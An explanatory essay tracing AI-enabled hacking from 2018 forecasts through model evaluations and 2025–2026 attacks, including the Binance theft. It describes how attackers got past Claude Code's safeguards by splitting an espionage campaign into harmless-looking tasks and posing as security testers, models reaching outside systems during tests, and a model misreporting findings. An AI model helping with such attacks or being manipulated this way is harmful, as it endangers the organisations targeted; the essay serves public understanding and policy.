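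The two kinds of warning also call for different precautions. A company that hears about a flaw can install a patch, but the patch will not protect it from the next flaw. To prepare for a wider breakdown, it can keep copies of its data offline and practise working without its computers, which helps whichever flaw the attackers use. Maersk had not prepared well for such a breakdown. NotPetya wiped every copy of the directory that controlled access to Maersk's network except one, on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

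## AI hacking, from forecast to demonstration

In 2018, when researchers made the best-known early forecasts that AI would automate hacking, the programs of the time were still bad at it.

Those forecasts came out of a workshop in Oxford on how people might deliberately misuse AI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI would change the economics of an attack. A crude email sent to a million people costs little but fools few, while an email tailored to one finance director often works but takes a week of research. If AI did the skilled work cheaply, attackers could send tailored emails to far more people. More people could carry out attacks, more often, and against victims who had not previously been worth the effort. The report also predicted that attackers would use AI to search software for vulnerabilities and to rewrite malicious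 programs until security tools no longer recognised them.

The forecast by Brundage and colleagues was a theoretical warning supported by a few small demonstrations. They acknowledged that they knew of no documented attack that had used AI, only experiments by security researchers. In one experiment, a program wrote tweets tailored to each target's interests, and many people clicked on the links. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which programs attacked one another while defending themselves. The winning program then did badly against human experts.

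It is hard to say whether the warning came true on time, because the report mostly used words such as "soon" and "rapidly". But it covered only technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, that is, by February 2023. By that standard, its forecast of automated hacking was too early. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even in spring 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks.

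The 2018 report also included a scenario in which attackers used systems that learned from experience how to beat particular defences. Instead, the strongest hacking ability has appeared in general-purpose models. Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of the 2018 report's 26 authors, had by then left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic.

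### California's bill and the demand for evidence

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow plans to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

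Eight members of Congress from California had already urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, in a letter that Casper and colleagues compare with the 1965 testimony on tobacco. The members objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons, and they preferred laws against problems people could already see, such as deepfakes and discrimination. They did not discuss hacking in particular, although the bill did. So the letter shows that some politicians wanted evidence of harm before they would regulate AI, but not that they had considered and rejected the warning about hacking.

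Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it selected models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a law that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Unlike the members of Congress, who had asked for evidence of harm, he wanted measurements of what models could do and how fast that was changing. Demonstrations can supply these before anybody is hurt. Newsom also asked a group of researchers for advice, which led to the California report by Bommasani and colleagues.

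Four months after the veto, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the risks from AI hacking "growing but currently limited". AI systems had found and exploited vulnerabilities in real open-source software without human help, and one had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which its developers then fixed. Attackers were starting to use AI but still needed expert knowledge. The report added that models were improving so quickly that it was difficult to rule out large-scale risks in the near term. In hindsight, its assessments of the current and near-term risks both look fair.

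### DARPA's contest for finding and repairing flaws

An outsider who wants to steal from a company's network has to find a vulnerability, turn it into a working exploit, and then get from the first machine to the one that holds what they want. A model may be good at one of these steps and poor at the others. In the Anthropic paper *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit, and to combine those blocks into a complete attack, worried them more than its skill at finding vulnerabilities.

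DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest with a final in August 2025, mainly tested how well systems could find vulnerabilities without human help, and also had them make repairs. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java, the kind of code that runs hospital and bank computers. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, compared with 37 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. They repaired 43 of the planted flaws and also found 18 real flaws already in the code. Each task cost about $152 on average.

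The contest showed that software could find flaws cheaply and fix many of them. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to produce an input that triggered it, which falls far short of breaking into a computer. The results do not measure any one model's ability, because the systems combined language models with older tools such as *fuzzers*. These feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes.

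In *capture-the-flag* contests, entrants break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest contests of 2025, ahead of 93 per cent of the human entrants. That was a large change from 2016, but the practice systems are much smaller than a company's network.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to selected companies and software developers because of its hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet access and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they ran many copies of the model at once,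 each working on a different file. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. Another copy then checked each report and discarded trivial ones.

The model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers number the data they send each other so that the receiver can report any gaps. The numbers eventually reach a maximum and start again from zero. OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by subtracting one from the other, which works as long as they are close together.

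An attacker can send a number from the opposite side of the clock. Seven o'clock is six hours before one o'clock and four hours after three o'clock, so it can count as both earlier than one and later than three. In OpenBSD, a number like this makes the system delete the only gap on its list and then try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, which crashes the computer. Anyone who could connect to the computer could crash it repeatedly.

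That flaw came out of about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of what it cost to find the flaw.

Some of the flaws were less useful to an attacker. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old mistake in FFmpeg, a program that many video services use. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it, but Anthropic thought it would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual computers apart, but failed to exploit it. It did write a working exploit for a file-sharing server on the FreeBSD operating system, which let someone without a password take complete control of the machine. One of its browser exploits combined four vulnerabilities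 and escaped from the *sandbox*, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit one evening and had a working one the next morning.

A test on Firefox shows how quickly AI models improved at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs on web pages. In several hundred attempts, it turned them into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The exploits attacked the engine without the browser's other protections in place, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in its next release.

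### How people checked the findings, and what they disputed

Most of the flaws involved memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm that such an error is real. Anthropic also paid outside security experts to check reports before sending them to the software's makers. The experts gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of the 198 reports they reviewed, and were within one level of the model's rating in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if this agreement held for the rest of the flaws, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. That is a big extrapolation from 198 reports, especially as Anthropic sent the worst-looking flaws for review first.

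Outsiders could examine few of the findings because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. Anthropic did publish fingerprints of some of the secret documents, using a newer hash function than MD5. When it releases a document, anyone can check it against its fingerprint. A match will prove that Anthropic had the document in April and has not changed it since, but readers cannot judge whether the flaw was serious until they see the contents.

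Some people questioned whether the model was much better than its rivals. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points to the British institute's tests of single skills, in which Mythos Preview completed more than 85 per cent of the "apprentice" tasks, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar scores. This is compatible with the large gap on Firefox, because an easy test can't distinguish between models that can all do most of it. The institute found a clearer difference when it asked the models to attack a whole network.

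### ExploitGym

In May 2026, researchers from four universities and institutes, with colleagues at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, published *ExploitGym*, a larger test of exploit-writing (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). It contains 898 vulnerabilities from real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. The researchers gave each model the source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggered it, and two hours to write an exploit that could run forbidden commands and retrieve a flag.

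The researchers supplied the flaw, so the tasks tested the ability to write an exploit separately from the ability to find a flaw. To test the effect of standard protections, they ran every task with the protections off and then repeated the successful ones with them on. One of these protections places a program's parts at random addresses in memory, so an attacker who overflows a buffer does not know which address to direct the program to.

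| Model | Protections off | Protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

The best model therefore exploited about 17 per cent of the flaws without protections and 5 per cent with them. These figures may be too low. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, each model had only one attempt, and when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still finding new exploits after the first two. On the other hand, Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, judged whether Mythos Preview had used the right flaw. In a check against human experts, it was wrong in 2 of 58 cases, both times crediting an exploit that had used a different flaw.

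Models also captured many flags by exploiting vulnerabilities other than the ones they were given. Mythos Preview captured 69 of its 226 flags this way, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes because they wanted to compare models on the same flaws, but the distinction would not matter to an attacker. In some cases the model had concluded that the flaw it was given was useless and searched the code for a better one.

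ExploitGym's main scores come from tests with the developers' safety filters turned off. When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters on and ordinary instructions, the filters blocked 88 per cent of attempts before the model used any tools, and the remaining attempts made no progress towards an exploit. The main scores therefore measure what the models are able to do, but are weak evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do.

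### Attacks on simulated networks

The British institute also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

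Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range that imitates industrial machinery, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. A month after those first results, a newer version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

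The institute also measures the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. Newsom had asked for this sort of trajectory data, but it did not exist when he vetoed the bill.

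In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside organisations' systems during security tests, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. These demonstrations were unplanned and involved real systems rather than ones built for testing.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many important, well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which it was still developing. Its earlier models had reached only the level below, "High".

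On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found two unknown flaws and used them in an exploit. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

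Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI's cooperation, reached a slightly more cautious conclusion. One of its test suites gives models goals to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software and devices, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of those rated "elite". It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. The browser exploit worked only because the test had turned off part of the sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

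Irregular says that Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. (Hardening a system means removing or blocking as many of its weak points as possible.) OpenAI says that Astra did break into hardened systems. The two may have had different degrees of hardening in mind, since the word has no fixed meaning. The difference matters for the first route to the Critical rating, which requires success against many hardened systems. It matters less for the second route, which concerns a complete attack on a network, and the British institute had a test for that kind of attack.

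### Zero Energy

The designers had put a weak route in the institute's earlier ranges for models to find. They left this out of a new range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on protecting computers, reviewed the design. The work took five months, and the institute expected the range to stay difficult for some time.

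Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time the AI Security Institute used it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

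Newspapers focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months the institute spent building the network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a network and breaking into one are different tasks. Nobody has published how long human hackers would take to break in.

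The institute was more interested in how the models got in. The models formed theories about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do on its ranges before. It says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it can reliably break into this network. Because every run attacked the same network, the results are weaker evidence of how many others it could break into. The institute plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, but there is no direct comparison yet with the newest models from Anthropic and Google.

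### How the targets differ from a defended company

None of these tests reproduces a whole attack on a well-defended company.

| Test | Step it shows | What the model started with | What the target lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's contest | Finding and repairing flaws | Source code | Any defence against attack |
| Mythos Preview's searches | Finding flaws, and some exploits | Source code, in most cases | A surrounding network |
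| ExploitGym | Writing exploits | A known flaw | Standard protections, in the main runs |
| The Last Ones | Moving through a network | Access to the network | Defenders and many security tools |
| Zero Energy | Moving through a network | More access than intended | A security team, cloud systems and users |

A set-up mistake in Zero Energy let the models reach more of the internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but their position was like that of an attacker who already had a foothold. In most real attacks, the attacker must first gain that foothold, for example by tricking an employee. The institute will test attacks with and without a foothold separately in its next version. The range was also smaller than most companies' networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

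The missing security team probably matters more. Zero Energy had automatic defences, but nobody was watching for intruders, so a model lost nothing by setting off alarms. In a well-run company, staff who notice an intruder can cut off the infected machine. GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at avoiding detection, although it had improved at nearly everything else. In Irregular's tests of evasion, it succeeded 52 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that is often detected may still do very well against the many organisations that have no one watching their networks at night.

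Tests can also understate what a model can do, and the institute describes its own results as a lower bound. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have reportedly given some models better supporting software and got more hacking ability out of them than pre-release tests had found.

The NCSC published a response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its main conclusions. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, particularly those that do not meet the government's basic security standards. It also thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, and says the tests do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

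Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, are about four to six months behind the best models. The NCSC therefore expects them to reach a similar level of hacking ability during 2027.

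## Recorded attacks that used AI

Spies were using AI against real organisations more than a year before any model solved Zero Energy. The risk that AI adds is the hardest thing to measure in such attacks, because hackers were breaking into networks long before they had AI.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had about 30 targets, which were technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they had got into a handful. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts as it found them and notified affected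 organisations.

The hackers had built a program that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to copies of the model. Each job, such as checking whether a password worked, looked harmless by itself. The hackers also told the model that they worked for a security company and were testing a client's defences.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the model scanned a target's systems, found a server that outsiders could trick into sending requests on their behalf, and wrote an exploit for it. A person reviewed the results and approved the attack, and the model then broke in. The model's part took one to four hours, and the person's two to ten minutes. In another example, the model logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied users' details, created an extra account so that the hackers could return, and sorted the data by its value to spies. That took two to six hours, plus five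 to twenty minutes for a person to review the findings and decide what to keep.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, according to a shorter summary from Anthropic. The model also slowed the hackers down by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery, so somebody had to check its results.

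Several outside experts thought the percentage was too high. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, said the campaign looked like "a hybrid model", in which people directed an AI that coordinated the work. She thought hackers could get similar efficiency from existing scripts. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was alarmed that an AI had largely coordinated them.

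The percentage also appears to leave out the work of building the program that ran the attacks. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people did this work and that it was the hardest part. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

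That estimate is more useful than the percentage for judging how much harm AI added. A government that wants to spy on 30 organisations can usually find ten hackers, so the campaign might well have gone ahead without AI. But the same software could let a criminal working alone, who cannot find ten hackers, attack 30 companies instead of one.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same intruders. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology companies and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had speeded up and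 which ordinary tools could have done.

The evidence that China was responsible is partly circumstantial. Klein mentioned overlaps with the equipment and habits of earlier Chinese groups. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking methods, describes them more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker could watch them, and guessed that they wanted to be noticed.

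Anthropic's records are still unusually good evidence that hackers used AI, since the company could see the requests they sent to its model. They are much weaker evidence of damage, because Anthropic did not name the victims or put a value on their losses. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people read the report, which is both an admission that criminals misused its product and an advertisement for what the product can do. CyberScoop opened its article by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said that the group targeted about 30 and breached a handful.

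### From "not yet observed" to "a marked rise"

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates. But on 22 September Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Little seemed to have changed six weeks later. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. He said developers of the Linux operating system's core, or kernel, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. But experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

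On 24 November, three NCSC officials wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). By that account, the rise had begun at least a month before Horne gave the warning.

Part of the explanation is that it takes time to learn about an attack. The victim has to notice the intruder, find out how they got in, recognise that AI was involved, and tell the authorities, who then need enough similar cases to see a trend. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is part of an annual review that Horne launched in November, but the review covered the year to 31 August, which ended just before the rise began.

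AI can also remove some of the clues used to identify hackers. Security companies have traditionally recognised them by the malicious programs they reuse. Analysts cited in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) say more hackers now build new software for each attack, which makes them harder to recognise.

The lack of recorded attacks in October was therefore weak evidence that AI was doing no harm, much as the lack of complaints in 1925 was weak evidence that leaded petrol was harmless. But detecting AI-assisted attacks seems to take weeks or months rather than decades. If AI had been causing a great deal of damage since the spring, somebody would probably have noticed by November.

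The earlier and later reports also covered different things. In September and early November, Martin described attacks and exploitation in general, while the NCSC officials described attacks that used AI. If burglars switched from crowbars to electric drills, the police would record a marked rise in burglaries with drills, even if the total number stayed the same. Similarly, some of the rise in AI-assisted attacks could come from hackers who were already active and switched to AI.

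Better detection could also explain some of the rise. The NCSC says that attacks by these tools are "noisy", meaning they generate a lot of activity that defenders can see. A company may therefore notice an AI agent that tries every way into its network but miss a patient human who tries only one. Investigators will also find a tool more often once they learn to recognise it. "A marked rise" is not a count, so it does not show how much of the increase these explanations could account for.

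The patching figures measure how many flaws people fixed, so they would go up even if only defenders used AI. Patching can also cause harm. Johnson reports that American policymakers were concerned in November about outages that seemed to result partly from the rush to patch flaws found by AI. If a bad patch shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would suffer a real loss involving AI, but it would not have been attacked.

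### Old weaknesses, cheaper attacks

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) blames "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI agent operate hacking tools. Developers originally made these for companies that wanted to test their own defences. Hackers reportedly used Artex, the framework that attracted the most attention, to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it.

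The officials stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents had no tools a typical hacker could not already get. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. An agent can take minutes to find a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Attackers can run these frameworks on free or cheap open-weight models, or on illegally resold access to commercial models. According to the NCSC, ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

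An attack can become much more common without any new technique if it becomes cheap enough. Suppose a criminal pays a hacker £1,000 for each attempt to break into a small company, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and a success brings in £50,000. The average return is £500 an attempt, so the criminal loses money and leaves small companies alone. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for £10, the criminal makes an average profit of £490 and has a reason to try every small company in the country. Brundage and colleagues predicted this kind of change in 2018.

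The security company CrowdStrike has described an attack that needed very little human work. Someone asked an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without saying which systems to examine or how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a *SQL injection* flaw, which lets an attacker type database commands into a website and have the database run them. Hackers have known about this technique since the 1990s.

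In the 2025 espionage campaign, by comparison, a person had to approve each move from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Eric Loui, the CrowdStrike analyst who described the Argentine case, said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many use older open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because the models' safeguards are easy to get around. CrowdStrike benefits from worry about such attacks because it sells protection against them, but the NCSC, which sells no such product, gives a similar description.

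In most of the accidental break-ins during security tests in the summer of 2026, the models got into outside organisations' systems by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, as Martin reported in September. The models were capable of far more difficult attacks, but getting into these systems did not require them.

People who deal with attacks for a living therefore tend to describe a serious but familiar problem. Horne said the risk was growing because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth that makes such fires so dangerous. Both expect many break-ins through neglected weaknesses, a different danger from a single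 AI system bringing down a country by itself.

Horne warned executives that they might one day have to explain why shops had no food and the lights were off. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. This warning is still theoretical, but it is now based partly on attacks that have already happened.

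### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The theft may be the largest in history. AI was involved, but it is difficult to say how much of the loss it caused.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the exchange's account of how the hackers got in:

| Date | What the hackers did | Reported role of AI |
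|---|---|---|
| June | Infected an engineer's computer through a tampered developer tool | None |
| September | Infected a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview | None |
| 20 October | Took control of systems used by two wallet developers | Binance's own internal AI tool |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and withdraw the money | None |

Binance caught the June infection, replaced the engineer's computer and reset his passwords. But by then the hackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with. They found a colleague who was looking for a new job and contacted him, posing as the project director of a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, they asked him to download a coding test that contained malware.

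The hackers used his computer and the internal AI tool to reach the two wallet developers. Nine days later they attacked the service that approves withdrawals. They took 233 million units of a currency called XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and others. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported that they had used an engineer's laptop to reach Binance's own systems and submit withdrawals from there. It reported no evidence that they had stolen the wallets' private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers.

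Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI was the only new element. He says the hackers otherwise relied on a poisoned piece of software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an engineer's account with too many permissions. "None of it required a model," he says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious behaviour on video calls, so Segal has a reason to emphasise the fake interview, but his list matches Binance's account.

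The AI tool may still have made a difference. The hackers used it to get from an engineer who could not give them the money to developers who worked on the wallets. If the tool could do things on those developers' computers that the engineer with the infected computer could not, it may have been essential to this route. If it only saved the hackers some searching and typing, they could probably have done the same by hand.

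Even if the tool was essential to that route, the hackers might have found another. They had already spent about five months on the theft and had fooled two engineers, so they could have arranged another false interview. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, which suggests that such groups keep trying. The FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, although North Korea denies it. In February 2025 the FBI blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. In that case the hackers had compromised the computer of a developer at one of Bybit's suppliers, and investigators did not report any use of AI.

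Every further attempt would also have given Binance another chance to catch the hackers, as it had in June. Most likely, they could have carried out the theft without AI, but the tool made it quicker or less likely to fail. To estimate how much the tool helped, an outside investigator would need to know what it was allowed to do and what the hackers asked it for.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. Binance first said its partners had frozen about $3 billion of the stolen money. By 3 November it put the amount frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, leaving about $3.45 billion that was neither. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, so the exchange should bear most of the cost.

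### Confirmed, probable and unproven harm

Hackers have used AI in successful attacks on real organisations. Anthropic saw them do it in 2025, and the NCSC has received reports from organisations in several sectors, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. Binance has acknowledged that hackers used its own AI tool against it. In all these cases, there is good evidence that hackers used AI and that the victims suffered harm, but much less evidence of how the victims would have fared if the hackers had not had AI.

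AI has probably increased the number of victims since September 2026. The NCSC and CrowdStrike describe the same kinds of attack, but attacks now take less work, which gives criminals a reason to attack more organisations. An attacker who types a few words to attack an Argentine healthcare organisation might not have spent several days on it. The European Commission's breach is a similar case, because reports link it to Artex but do not show that the hackers needed Artex.

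No one has proven that AI caused large losses that would not have happened otherwise. The Binance theft caused a large loss, but the hackers might have managed it without the AI tool. None of the attacks described here is known to have killed anyone or cut off a city's electricity, and none was a catastrophic attack in which an AI system chose its own victims and acted without human direction.

Better records could settle some of this. If an agency counted all serious break-ins the same way before and after September, it could see whether the total had risen or hackers had only changed their tools. If it also recorded how long each break-in took and how much of the work people did, it could begin to estimate how many victims would not have been hacked if the attackers had lacked AI.

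## Whether AI hacking fits the pattern

People who warn about AI hacking make at least two claims. The milder one is that attacks will become more common, faster and cheaper. The stronger one is that AI agents could take over much of the internet within months. The pattern of the earlier cases may therefore fit one claim but not the other. Only the milder claim has enough of a record to compare with leaded petrol, ozone and MD5.

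### Lead, ozone, MD5 and AI hacking

| | Leaded petrol | Ozone | MD5 | AI hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning? | Yes: substance, route and slow build-up | Mostly: right chemicals, but not the place | Yes: collisions and forged signatures | Partly: kinds of attack, but few dates or amounts |
| Dismissed? | In part | By some governments | In part, through slow replacement | Rarely in words, often in practice |
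| Time from demonstration to harm | No gap: exposure began with the first sales | No gap: the 1985 readings showed existing damage | Just over a year | About a year |
| Reversible? | No, for the children exposed | Yes, over decades | Mostly, but not stolen secrets | Mostly, but not stolen secrets |
| Adversary who adapts? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

MD5 is the closest match to AI hacking. In both cases researchers described an attack, others carried it out in a test, and spies used something similar soon afterwards. AI systems were exploiting flaws in real software by 2024, and Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign in September 2025. But software makers could replace MD5, a single hash function, with a better one. AI hacking has no similar fix, because the ability comes with general skill at writing code.

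The early warnings about AI were specific about methods but vague about timing. In January 2024 the NCSC gave a clearer timeframe, saying that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact" of cyberattacks over the next two years. British intelligence analysts use "almost certain" for a probability of about 95 per cent or more. But the NCSC did not say how large the increase would be, so even a very small one would have made the forecast true.

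The comparison is weakest on whether the warnings were dismissed. The NCSC, a government agency, gave the warning itself. In June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* called on business leaders to act at once. Many long-standing weaknesses were still there for AI to find in November, when the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed them on "tech on the cheap". But a company that has put off replacing an old server since 2015 was neglecting ordinary security advice rather than rejecting a warning about AI, and AI has made that neglect more dangerous.

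Most damage from hacking is easier to undo than damage from lead, which permanently lowered children's intelligence. A company can restore its computers from backups. A slow response to hacking therefore tends to do less harm, although spies keep whatever they have copied and a patient may miss treatment before the hospital's computers are working again.

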